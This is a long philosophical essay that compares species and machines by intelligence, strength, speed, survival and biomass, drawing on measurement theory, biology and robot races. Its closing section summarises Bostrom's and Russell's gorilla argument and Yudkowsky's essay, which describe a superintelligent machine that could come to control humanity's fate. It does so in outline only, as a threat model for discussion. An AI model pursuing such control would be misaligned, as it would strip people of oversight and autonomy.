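# Is Intelligence the Right Criterion for Comparing Species and Machines?

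## What a comparison between a species and a machine requires

People rank animals, humans and machines by intelligence. The habit goes back to the ladder of nature, an idea with roots in antiquity that placed all living things in one line with humans at or near the top. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it, and they often write of "human-level" systems and of "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Ranking by strength, speed, survival, numbers or power over others would give a different order each time, so anyone who chooses intelligence should explain why. The usual reason is that intelligence gave humans control of the planet and might give machines the same. Critics reply that intelligence is not one quantity, or that it is irrelevant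 to whose suffering matters.

### Better in what respect

Ruth Chang, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on values that resist comparison, argues that "better" and "higher" compare two things with respect to some value V, so the claim that x is better than y is incomplete until V is specified. Philosophy may be better than pushpin (an old children's game) for gaining a kind of understanding, and worse for relaxation or for training the hand and eye. The point also applies outside ethics. One rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but it cannot simply be greater.

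In a comparison of species and machines, V is the criterion, and changing it can change the ranking even if the abilities of the things compared stay the same. Take a human, a cheetah, a construction crane, a bacterium and a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots, which learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more). The crane lifts the most weight, and the cheetah runs fastest. Bacteria are by far the most numerous, and their lineage is by far the oldest. (Counting them means switching from one bacterium to bacteria as a kind, which causes problems of its own.) Only the human and the language model can summarise a contract.

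Some criteria do not apply to every species or machine, and in those cases the entry is blank rather than low. A language model has no running speed, so it would be a mistake to rank it last for speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such cases "noncomparable", as tastiness does not apply to the number four.

### A working definition of intelligence

A working definition of intelligence, adapted from Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), is the capacity to use information to reach goals across a range of environments. A being has more general intelligence the more goals it can reach and the more environments it can reach them in. Even a very simple thing that uses information will succeed in some environments, but no finite being could succeed in all of them. Humans, for example, fail at nearly everything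 in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that calling a language model stupid because its server has no power in the desert would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming humans for performing poorly in the water.

One rival definition, common among psychologists and adopted by Hoffmann (2023) in *Fighting human hubris*, centres on the ability to adapt to the environment. It has a drawback for comparing species and machines, because it ties intelligence to survival by definition, and whether the two go together is one of the things worth finding out.

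The working definition distinguishes intelligence from several things people confuse with it, including skill at a single task. The best chess program, for example, cannot find its way to city hall. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this alone establishes human-level general intelligence. They argue that solving such puzzles may go along with other abilities in people, but that this is a correlation within one species. Pigeons can fly home from more than 100 km away, yet Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, because evolution equips most members of the species with the skill. That reason seems weak, since nearly every human child learns to talk and most people count that towards human intelligence. The better reason not to count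 homing as intelligence is that it serves only one goal.

Knowledge also differs from intelligence. An encyclopedia holds plenty of information but reaches no goals with it. Since Raymond Cattell in 1943, psychologists have distinguished "fluid" abilities, which draw as little as possible on what a person already knows, from "crystallised" ones such as vocabulary. Fluid abilities decline with age, while crystallised ones grow. The distinction is harder to draw in practice for language models, because they have absorbed so much text that a tester often cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it.

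The definition concerns only what a system can get done, so it does not include consciousness, or having experiences. Pothos and Widdows likewise list self-awareness separately from the capacity for complex inference, and they find that chatbots fall short on self-awareness but not on complex inference. They also think that humanity's greatest achievements needed both. Finally, rationality means choosing what best fits one's own beliefs and aims. A program that never makes a bad move at noughts and crosses is perfectly rational within that game but barely intelligent. A brilliant chemist who wants to quit smoking but lights another cigarette is acting irrationally despite being highly intelligent.

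### What the numbers can mean

Suppose a criterion is settled and somebody produces scores. How much the scores license depends on the type of scale. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. Leaving aside numbers that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts, there are three types:

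| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | What one may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness of minerals | Any that keep the order | "Harder than" |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | "Twice as big a rise" |
| Ratio | Length, speed, temperature in kelvin | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | "Twice as long" |

A car at 100 km/h is going twice as fast as one at 50 km/h, and the ratio is the same in miles per hour because zero means no motion in either unit. Ratios of Celsius temperatures change with the scale because Celsius has an arbitrary zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of objects at 60 °C and 30 °C. The ratio is 2 in Celsius, about 1.6 in Fahrenheit (140 and 86 degrees), and about 1.1 in kelvin, where zero is the lowest possible temperature.

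The ratio between two IQ scores also depends on convention, because test designers choose the average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15. A score of 140 is twice a score of 70, but on a scale with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of more than 2.5. Stevens placed intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones. He thought psychologists had no need to define zero intelligence, because the human attributes they measure are usually present in an amount that is large compared with the differences between people. That is reasonable for a sample of humans, but not for a comparison that includes bacteria.

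If the scale is only ordinal, even averages can mislead. Say two tested animals of one species score 1 and 9, and two of another species score 4 and 5. The first species averages 5 and the second 4.5. Taking the square root of every score keeps all four animals in the same order, but the averages become 2 and about 2.12, so the second species now leads. Stevens advised caution about conclusions drawn from such averages, but he did not want to ban them because in practice they often lead to fruitful results.

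Forecasts about AI face the same problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless intelligences can be placed in a single order. Exponential growth also requires a ratio scale, because it means multiplying by the same factor in each equal period of time. A ranking alone cannot distinguish exponential from linear growth, since taking logarithms of an exponential curve turns it into a straight line without changing any system's rank.

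*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explores whether machine ability could be measured on a ratio scale. It proposes a test in which an item's difficulty depends on how hard the item is for a reference machine, itself a language model, to describe. If the resulting abilities lie on a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should alter only the unit, as going from kelvin to rankine does, and add no offset. The paper correlated the abilities of twelve examinees across three reference machines, but a correlation cannot by itself detect an offset, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The paper presents the exercise as an empirical check on a possibility rather than as a result, and it deals only with machines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) considers the harder case of a common scale for humans and AI, and raises the objection that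 difficulty may work so differently in the two that such a scale is wishful thinking.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes measurement as finding numbers that mirror a relation such as "is at least as capable as". Even an ordinal scale requires that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. Attributes as mixed as those of AI systems may not meet this condition. So "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning at present, and "more intelligent" has one only where the order is consistent. Where it is consistent, the lack of a unit matters little. As Chang observes, one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

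### Who or what is in the comparison

"The human" in a comparison might be one person, a research group with its library and instruments, or the whole species. "The model" might be the network alone, answering from what it has stored, the same network with web search and a calculator, or ten thousand copies working at once. This is the unit problem, and it is easy to change units halfway through an argument. Bostrom, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes a future machine that first matches a human baseline (roughly, the level of some stated group of people) and later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. It is not obvious that a person and a civilisation can be measured on the same scale.

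The difference is large for humans in particular. Pothos and Widdows use Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman's phrase "community of knowledge" for the fact that even simple parts of daily life depend on many contributions from other people, most of which any one person knows nothing about. Quantum mechanics is an achievement of such a community, connected across generations by writing. Comparing it with what one chimpanzee can do means comparing the accumulated work of many people with the abilities of a single animal. Language models also complicate the comparison because they have learned from much of the same writing, so even the "bare" model contains a good deal of human culture.

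A separate difficulty is that running more copies of an AI system adds labour without making the system smarter. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses models of AI research in which the total labour AI supplies is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. Doubling the computing power therefore doubles the labour. Ord calls runaway growth of this kind a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. The pace of research in these models is proportional to labour raised to a power no greater than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If that power were one half, doubling the labour would speed research up by about 41%.

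Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence belongs to agents in contexts, never to agents alone. They start from intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, comparable to the fragility of a glass. A disposition, they argue, belongs to the system that would actually produce the result. For example, a battery, a wire and a socket are disposed to light a bulb only in combination. Three people with Alzheimer's disease illustrate how this applies to navigation. Otto, in Manhattan, reaches the museum eventually, because the street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto has a notebook of directions and gets there far more reliably. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and cannot find his car at all. Because what each can do depends on the notebook or the grid as well as the brain, Barack and Jaegle count the notebook and the grid as parts of the system that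 navigates.

They consider the obvious objection that a plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant, so a notebook need not be part of the navigator. They answer that only surroundings that matter for the type of task at hand should count. Oxygen is excluded because a person needs it for everything, but the notebook counts. By the same rule, a model's electricity would be excluded and its search tool would count. They admit that the rule has gaps. Language serves nearly every human task, so it should be excluded too, yet they name it as part of the context that makes humans intelligent.

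They infer from the thesis that intelligence is incommensurable between agents. They imagine Fred, a Stone Age master who makes the finest hand axes of his time, and George, who in the year 3000 pushes buttons, often inattentively, on a machine that makes far better tools. George would rank higher by output or on a modern aptitude test, while Fred would rank higher by mastery relative to his peers or on a test of the skills his world required. Raising both from infancy in George's world would not settle who is more intelligent, because the patience and deference that carried Fred through a long apprenticeship might be of little use there.

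The story shows that "who is more intelligent, Fred or George?" is an incomplete question, but not that the two can't be compared. Barack and Jaegle allow comparisons once the task, context and measure are fixed. For example, if the measure is arrivals at the museum, Otto does better with a notebook than without one. We can accept this without deciding whether the notebook is literally part of Otto. A comparison between a species and a machine should likewise specify the unit being compared and its equipment, along with the criterion. A mathematics exam with a calculator is a different task from the same exam without one, for both people and models. How to combine results across many tasks and contexts remains open, and depends on how much weight each gets.

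### Four purposes of comparing

Chang also notes that what matters in a comparison depends on the choice someone has to make. Someone choosing between two philosophers should judge them by talent when filling a teaching post, but by dress when awarding the title of Nattiest Philosopher. People compare species and machines for at least four purposes, and the right criterion may depend on the purpose.

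When the aim is to predict performance on a task, the unit of comparison is whatever would do the task. A hospital that wants its scans read cares about the accuracy of the system it would actually use, which might be a model with a radiologist checking its output. A comparison meant to predict survival uses lineages instead. Hoffmann holds that intelligence correlates only superficially, perhaps even negatively, with most measures of evolutionary success, though he offers little evidence for this.

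A third purpose is to predict who will control whom, where control means the power to decide what happens to others and to their shared environment. Holm and Banerjee (2024) remark in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines* that humans "conquered the world" without being better than other animals at every task (dogs are much better with smells and sounds), and that a killer robot could threaten people without being very intelligent. Other comparisons are meant to settle which beings have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. For that purpose, whether a being can suffer may matter more than what it can do, and the working definition of intelligence does not specify whether an intelligent being can suffer.

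## Strength, speed, survival and numbers as yardsticks

### Strength and speed

Strength and speed are the easiest criteria to measure, since both have ratio scales and agreed units. Engineers were comparing animals with machines by strength, or more exactly power, more than two centuries ago. In the 1780s James Watt was selling steam engines to mill and brewery owners who still drove their machinery with horses, and they wanted to know how many horses an engine would replace. Watt reckoned that one horse could raise 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, which is about 746 watts.

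Horsepower describes steady work over a shift, because that was what a mill owner paid for. A strong horse can deliver nearly 15 horsepower for a few seconds, so a 5-horsepower engine does more work than the horse over a working day but is less powerful in a short pull.

Dividing strength by body mass changes the order again. An elephant can carry far more than an ant but less than its own weight, while an ant can carry several times its own. Most of this difference comes from geometry. A muscle's force grows with its cross-section, and so with the square of an animal's length, while weight grows with the cube. An animal of the same shape but ten times as long has 100 times the strength and 1,000 times the weight. If a 5-milligram ant that could carry ten times its weight were enlarged to the 70 kg of a person, it would be about 241 times as long and could carry only about 4% of its weight,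 or 3 kg. Dividing strength by mass to the power of two thirds corrects for this effect of size, and the ant then loses its lead. Raw strength, strength per kilogram and size-corrected strength are all reasonable measures, but they rank animals differently.

Which species is faster depends on the distance. In 2012 a cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. But cheetahs stop sprinting after a few hundred metres. In Llanwrtyd Wells, in Wales, people race every year against horses with riders over some 35 km of hills, and the people have won several times since 2004, though they would have no chance over one kilometre.

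Humanoid robots have recently joined these contests. Only six of the 21 robots in Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon, in April 2025, finished, and the fastest took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later, a robot called Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, won the second race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds in Lisbon the month before. The robots had their own lane, and people helped Lightning up after it hit a barricade and fell near the end.

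A remote-controlled robot, also from Honor, finished before Lightning, in 48:19. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots steered themselves and that the scoring rules gave those robots an advantage. Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*, a reposted news story and the weakest source here, reports that remote-controlled times were multiplied by 1.2. That would turn 48:19 into 57:59, slower than Lightning's time and 39 seconds slower than Kiplimo's. So even in a timed race over a measured course, the organisers had to decide what they were comparing.

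In August 2026, robots also beat human records on the track at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. The track times below are from BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026), and the last row is from Men's Fitness' *A robot tried an Antarctic ultra. It lasted 3 km* (2026).

| Event | Robot | Human | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | Robot, by 10% |
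| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | Robot, by 11% |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s | Robot, by 31% |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | Robot, by 12% |
| 100 miles at about −24 °C | Stopped after about 3 km | 17 h 2 min 24 s | Human |

The sprinting robots and the Antarctic robot are different machines, and the Antarctic one was only 80 cm tall. It stopped because its battery failed in the cold, and it might well have gone further with a better one. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that the robots on the track ran in their own categories and under their own conditions. They also could not stop, so they ran into a padded wall at full speed and needed help afterwards. Bolt would have won a race that required the runners to stop and stand still after 100 metres. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that roboticists were unimpressed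 by the sprint record and consider running fast the easy part of the problem.

Endurance can be measured by time or by energy use. RAIBO2, a four-legged South Korean robot, finished a marathon on one battery charge in November 2024. Any good club runner would beat its time of 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds, but UA.News' *RAIBO2 robot completes marathon without recharging* gives its energy use for travel as 0.25, against 0.37 for humans (lower is better).

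Machines were faster than humans long before the Beijing robot races. George and Robert Stephenson's locomotive *Rocket* reached nearly 50 km/h in 1829, while Usain Bolt averaged less than 38 km/h in his record race. Few people concluded that locomotives rank above humans. The Beijing races made news because the machines had two legs, and limiting a contest to two-legged machines is a choice about which machines to compare with humans. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University cited in Smithsonian magazine, thinks the half-marathon shows the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any scientific advance.

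A sceptic might say that people prefer intelligence as the criterion because humans rank highest by it. For the comparison with animals, this suspicion stands, and it is a good reason to ask for an argument in favour of intelligence. The history does not suggest that people turned to intelligence because engines had overtaken them in strength. Oxen and horses were always stronger than their owners, so the ladder of nature, which is much older than the steam engine, could not have placed humans at the top for their strength.

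### The debate between Mayr and Sagan

Survival is a more serious rival to intelligence as a yardstick than speed is, because natural selection works through survival and reproduction, and intelligence may be just one of many ways to achieve them. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued about a similar question in 1995 and 1996, when they debated whether to search for radio signals from other civilisations (SETI). Their exchange appeared as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*.

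Mayr listed eight conditions for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence to succeed and judged six of them improbable. The only one he called "highly improbable" was that life elsewhere would evolve towards high intelligence. He based this on the history of life on Earth. For about 2 billion years after life began, there were only simple cells without a nucleus, and none of their 50 to 100 lineages became intelligent. Fungi, plants and animals came later, and no fungus or plant became intelligent either. Among the 60 to 80 early animal lineages, only the chordates produced intelligence, and among the chordates only the vertebrates, then only the mammals, then only one of about 24 orders of mammals. Mayr guessed that there are 30 million species today and that a species lasts 100,000 years on average. From this he estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have ever lived, of which one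 founded a civilisation.

Mayr's figure of 50 billion species is very rough, as he admitted. If 30 million species were alive at a time and each lasted 100,000 years, the total would reach 50 billion in only about 167 million years, and life is more than twenty times as old as that. Mayr must have assumed far fewer species for most of the past. But the argument holds whether the figure is 5 billion or 500 billion.

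He offered two possible reasons for the rarity of high intelligence. Natural selection may not favour it, since millions of species survive without it. Or it may be extraordinarily difficult to evolve, because brains use a lot of energy and the human brain needed an unusual combination of circumstances. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times.

Sagan agreed that evolution does not plan for intelligence, but objected that SETI requires only a creature that can build a radio telescope, not a second human. There may be many routes to such a creature, and even if each is unlikely, their combined probability may be substantial. He wrote that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. He also argued that a civilisation needs radio technology to survive in the long run, because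 it must detect and deflect asteroids and comets. He put the chance of an impact that would destroy civilisation at about one in 2,000 per century.

Mayr answered that if it were better to be smart, bacteria, fungi and plants should have evolved intelligence. Intelligence evolved in only one of the more than 28 animal phyla, with the cephalopods (octopuses and squid) as a doubtful second case. He also found the asteroid argument unrealistic, because surviving one impact would not select for the ability to build electronics before the next.

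In reply, Sagan pointed out that bacteria and other single-celled organisms are our ancestors, so in that sense they did evolve smartness. His main objection was to arguing from a single planet. If we may generalise from Earth, we can expect a planet like it to produce a technological species well within its star's lifetime, since Earth has done so with about 5 billion years still to go. If we may not, Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is not evidence about other planets either. Sagan also doubted that the single success was a fair count, because the first group to develop advanced technology may eliminate others that would have developed it later. The Aztecs, for example, might eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans had not destroyed their civilisation.

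Neither side changed its position much, and Mayr ended by saying that he had been discussing the chance of detecting intelligence with the available means, not whether it exists.

Sagan seems right about the single planet. He and Mayr both started from one success, but Mayr divided by the number of species to get one in 50 billion, and Sagan divided by the number of planets to get one in one. We can't infer much about the underlying odds from either rate, because any planet where somebody asks the question must have produced at least one intelligent species, however rare such species are.

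One of Mayr's two explanations for the rarity of high intelligence is that it is hard to acquire. If so, it may still be a great advantage to whoever has it, so rarity alone cannot show that it is useless. Mayr's rebuttal also assumes that if being smart is better, it must be better for every living thing. A caption in the published debate describes a sponge, which sits in one place filtering food from seawater. If someone pushes it through a fine mesh, the separated cells reassemble into another sponge. It is hard to see how a brain would help it. Whether intelligence is better depends on how an organism lives, and Sagan's phrase "other things being equal" obscures the resources a brain requires.

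### Whether cleverer animals do better

Biologists have since tested Sagan's claim within species, where it is easier to hold other things equal. They test learning, memory or self-control in wild or captive animals, then record how long each animal lives or how many young it raises. These measures stand in for fitness, an animal's genetic contribution to later generations. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025) collected 45 such studies of 26 species, which reported 211 relationships between a test result and a measure of fitness. Of these, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Better performers had higher fitness in 48 of the remaining cases, and worse performers did in 14.

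If cognition made no difference and researchers published every result, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 11 significant results out of 211, split evenly between the two directions. The actual count of 48 against 14 is well above that, so being smart probably brings some advantage, though it is hard to say how much. Madden and colleagues found that larger studies were less likely to report an effect, as one would expect if small studies with lucky results get published more easily. Nearly 70% of the significant results held only under some restriction, such as for one sex or one age group, and none of the studies was pre-registered. Birds accounted for 153 of the 211 relationships. The review also counts results without weighing effect sizes, because Madden and colleagues doubted that a formal meta-analysis of such mixed data would be robust.

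They did find links with survival more often than links with reproduction. In their model, the probability of a significant result was 0.43 for survival and 0.09 for reproduction. The difference may be due more to measurement than to biology, since most of the reproductive data covered a single year in the life of animals that breed for many years.

Studies like these could easily miss a real effect. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues point out in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (2025) that most last only two or three years, often with few animals. If a good memory matters mainly in one harsh winter out of twenty, a three-year study will usually miss its benefit. In social species, less clever animals can follow cleverer ones to food, which evens out their fitness. And if past selection has already made every member of a species clever enough for its usual problems, the remaining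 differences will have little effect on fitness, even though the species would die out without the ability. Similarly, a survey of healthy adults would not reveal how much people need a working heart, because all of them have one.

Sol and colleagues also write that null and negative findings are relatively rare, which is hard to reconcile with the 149 null results in a review from the same journal issue. Perhaps they were counting studies, while the review's figure counts relationships. A study that tests five relationships and finds an effect in only one will usually emphasize that one.

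Individual cases are more informative than the totals. Mountain chickadees hide food for the winter, and those with better spatial memory are more likely to live until spring. Researchers have also shown that this ability is heritable in the species. Great tit females that solved a test problem laid more eggs but deserted their nests more often, so they gained little or nothing overall. Young pheasants that were slow to unlearn an association survived better than those that unlearned it quickly.

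Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, tested 198 grey mouse lemurs in Madagascar and found that those with better scores on cognitive tests lived longer. Heavier lemurs and more exploratory ones also lived longer, though the exploratory ones did worse on the tests. Apparently a mouse lemur can do well by being careful and accurate or by being bold and well fed. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, studied 38 southern pied babblers, a South African bird, and found that those with lower overall scores raised more fledglings a year, the opposite of Sagan's rule.

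The count of 48 to 14 does not support Hoffmann's suggestion that intelligence may correlate negatively with evolutionary success. But the link biologists have found between intelligence and survival is much too weak for either to stand in for the other.

### Brain size, extinction and invasion

Comparisons between species cover longer periods and bigger differences, but the measure is cruder. Researchers cannot test the memory of extinct animals such as ground sloths, so they measure brain size or, for fossils, the volume of the space inside the skull.

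Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, a period of rapid climate change in which humans also spread across the globe. The living species had brains 83% larger than extinct species of the same body size. The gap fell to 53% after allowing for differences between orders of mammals, and to 14% after allowing for the whole family tree. So most of the raw difference comes from whole groups with small brains, such as the giant sloths and the armadillo-like glyptodonts. Those groups lived in South America, and the small-brained giant marsupials lived in Australia. On both continents, the animals had never met human hunters and extinctions were especially heavy, which makes it hard to separate the effects of brain size and geography.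 Body size was the most important factor, but models that also included brain size predicted extinction better than models with body size alone.

Large brains could also make extinction more likely. Mammals with large brains for their size tend to have longer pregnancies and fewer young, so their populations recover slowly from losses. In 2016 Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues analysed 474 living mammal species and found that larger brains indirectly raise the risk of extinction through this slow reproduction, with no direct benefit to offset it. The survival of large-brained species is weaker evidence against this effect than Dembitzer and colleagues suggest, because large brains could have been a net advantage in one period despite slowing reproduction. The two studies also concern different threats. Flexible behaviour may have helped animals cope with spear hunters and shifting pastures,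 but it may be of little use against logging.

People have carried thousands of species to unfamiliar places, creating a kind of natural experiment. Earlier work found that birds and mammals with relatively large brains establish themselves more often. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, looked for the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles, using 561 introductions of 72 species. Species with larger brains were more successful in six of seven regions, although in three of those six the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In Australasia, species with smaller brains did better. The researchers suggest that food is scarce there and that the benefits of a big brain don't justify the energy it uses. If they are right, the value of a big brain depends on the local food supply.

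None of this measures intelligence directly, and brain size is no use as a proxy for machine intelligence. Brain size follows body size so closely that researchers subtract the brain size expected for an animal's body and compare what remains. That remainder depends on which animals they use to set the expectation. A larger brain may also serve sight, smell or movement, and Amiel and colleagues say they cannot distinguish better thinking from better senses and coordination in their data. Animals with small brains can do surprisingly well. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* credits African grey parrots with the intelligence of a human child, despite brains much smaller than one might expect.

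### Mass, numbers, duration and range

Species can also be compared by how well they have done so far, rather than by what helps them survive. One measure is total living mass. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) drew on hundreds of studies to estimate this at about 550 billion tonnes, counting only carbon so that differences in water content would not matter. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes (more than 82%), bacteria 70 billion (13%), fungi 12 billion, and all animals together 2 billion (0.4%). Humans account for 0.06 billion (0.01%). The percentages come from Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life*. It would take about 70 trillion people to match the mass of everything alive.

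Estimates for microbes are uncertain. The figure for bacteria could be off by a factor of ten, and Bar-On and colleagues give plants only a 90% chance of ranking first by mass. About 70% of plant mass is stems and trunks, mostly wood, which has little metabolic activity. If we exclude wood and the very slow-metabolizing bacteria deep underground, plants still rank first, but their total falls to about 150 billion tonnes.

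Humans rank near the top among single species by biomass. Their share of the total sounds tiny because it is compared with the shares of whole kingdoms. Antarctic krill contain about 0.05 billion tonnes of carbon, as do all termite species combined. If there are 30 million living species, as Mayr guessed, the average species holds one 30-millionth of the total, and humans hold more than 3,000 times that. Humans also weigh more than eight times as much as all wild mammals combined. In 2023, Lior Greenspoon and colleagues published newer figures for mammals, in live weight: about 390 million tonnes of humans and 630 million tonnes of livestock, compared with 20 million tonnes of wild land mammals and 40 million tonnes of wild marine mammals.

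Livestock is a difficult case for treating mass as a measure of success. Cattle and pigs outweigh humans, and domestic poultry outweighs all wild birds about three to one. But the numbers of these animals depend entirely on what humans want from them, which measures of mass and number don't capture.

Each measure of success produces its own ranking:

| Measure | In front | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Living mass | Plants | About 0.01% of the total, but near the top among single species |
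| Number of individuals | Bacteria; among animals, nematode worms | About 8 billion |
| Duration of a body form | Cyanobacteria, perhaps 3.5 billion years | About 300,000 years |
| Range of habitats | Bacteria, from soil and sea to rock below the sea floor | All continents, with the help of clothing, fire and trade |

Duration is hard to use as a yardstick. Some palaeontologists dispute whether the oldest supposed cyanobacteria are fossils of living things at all, although forms about 950 million years old closely resemble living ones. Another problem, which lies behind Sagan's remark about our ancestors, is that all known life seems to share a common origin, so every lineage alive today, including ours, is equally old. Only a particular form or species can be older than another. If the measure is survival to the present, all living species are tied, and Aeon accordingly calls each of them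 our equal in the "success game".

Ranking species by mass or numbers has almost nothing to do with intelligence. Nematodes have a few hundred nerve cells and trees have none. A defender of intelligence could reply that humans largely caused the recent changes in these figures, but that shows control, which is a different criterion from survival. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that since before the great extinctions the mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth, while the total mass of mammals has risen fourfold because of people and their livestock. Plant mass has roughly halved since civilisation began.

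### Survival for a machine

It is not clear what would count as survival for a machine. A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, which do nothing until a computer runs them. Its owner can copy the file exactly, run thousands of copies at once, or store it for ten years and start it again unchanged. A virus is perhaps the nearest thing in nature, since it is also inert until it enters a cell whose machinery can copy it.

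If a model survives as long as a copy of its file exists, survival is easy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, including models it no longer offers to users. By this measure a retired model survives as well as a popular one, and so does any other file on the same disk. If running copies are counted instead, the leading model is the one that most people choose to run, perhaps because it is cheap, and its numbers, like the chicken's, depend on human demand. If descendants are counted, it is unclear what they have inherited, because a company may train a new model from scratch that shares no weights with the old one, only methods, data and a brand name.

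Robots are more like animals here, because a body can run out of energy or break. Cold stopped the humanoid robot in Antarctica much as it can kill an animal, but the robot would work again once warmed and recharged.

The philosopher Deery, in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, thinks this difference is central to what intelligence is. Deery argues that survival needs do the most to shape intelligence in an evolved species and are the proper measure of it. Evolution does not shape artificial systems, so their makers would have to supply an equivalent, either by representing it explicitly in the system or by replicating what evolution does. Deery holds that nobody knows how to do this with hand-written rules, deep learning (training large networks on data, as in language models) or a mixture of the two. Deery concludes that we cannot currently build machines that are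 intelligent in anything like the way members of an evolved species are.

This has some merit as a warning against careless comparisons. A chickadee's memory for hidden seeds makes sense only given the winters it has to survive, and a test that ignored them could easily underrate the bird. Sol and colleagues make a related complaint about the pheasants. A laboratory test of unlearning may not measure what a young pheasant needs in the wild, so the slow learners that survived may have been clever in a way the test missed.

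But the needs that shaped an ability are not necessarily the right measure of it. Human hands evolved among people who climbed and made tools, yet we judge pianists by their playing. Much of what people count as human intelligence, including algebra and chess, serves no survival need or only a remote one, so Deery's measure, taken strictly, would leave it out. Broadening "survival needs" to cover everything humans use their minds for would include algebra, but the measure would then have little to do with survival. Like the definition Hoffmann adopts, Deery's measure also links intelligence to survival by definition, although the animal studies have so far found only a weak and patchy link.

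The claim that machines have no equivalent of evolution is also hasty. Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to improve its score, and developers keep the versions that do well and drop the rest, which is a kind of selection. Deery could fairly answer that this process selects for tasks that people set, not for staying alive, and so makes something unlike an animal. That may be true, and it would support the modest conclusion that machine intelligence has a different origin and perhaps a different character, but it would not show that a machine is less intelligent by the working definition. Giving a machine survival needs would not obviously make it more intelligent either. A robot vacuum cleaner tracks its battery and returns to its charger before it runs out, which no language model does for itself, yet nobody thinks the vacuum cleaner is the more intelligent of the two.

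## The argument that intelligence matters most because it gives control

The best case for choosing intelligence as the criterion starts from the fact that gorillas depend on people, but not the reverse. Differences in mass, numbers or years do not explain this.

### The gorilla comparison

Nick Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* (2014) by arguing that humans owe their dominant position to cleverer brains, although other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. Just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, he wrote, the fate of humans could come to depend on a much more intelligent machine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019) and asked whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains such machines.

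Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an evolutionary version of this argument in the institute's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*. In his account, predators and prey competed for ages with claws, shells and venom, and no species won everywhere. Humans had none of these and were physically weak, yet they went on to make swords, aircraft and nuclear weapons and to reach the Moon. Yudkowsky complains that people associate "intelligence" with chess skill and social ineptitude, and object that success also takes charisma or that intelligence is no match for a gun. He replies that charisma also comes from the brain and that guns are products of intelligence.

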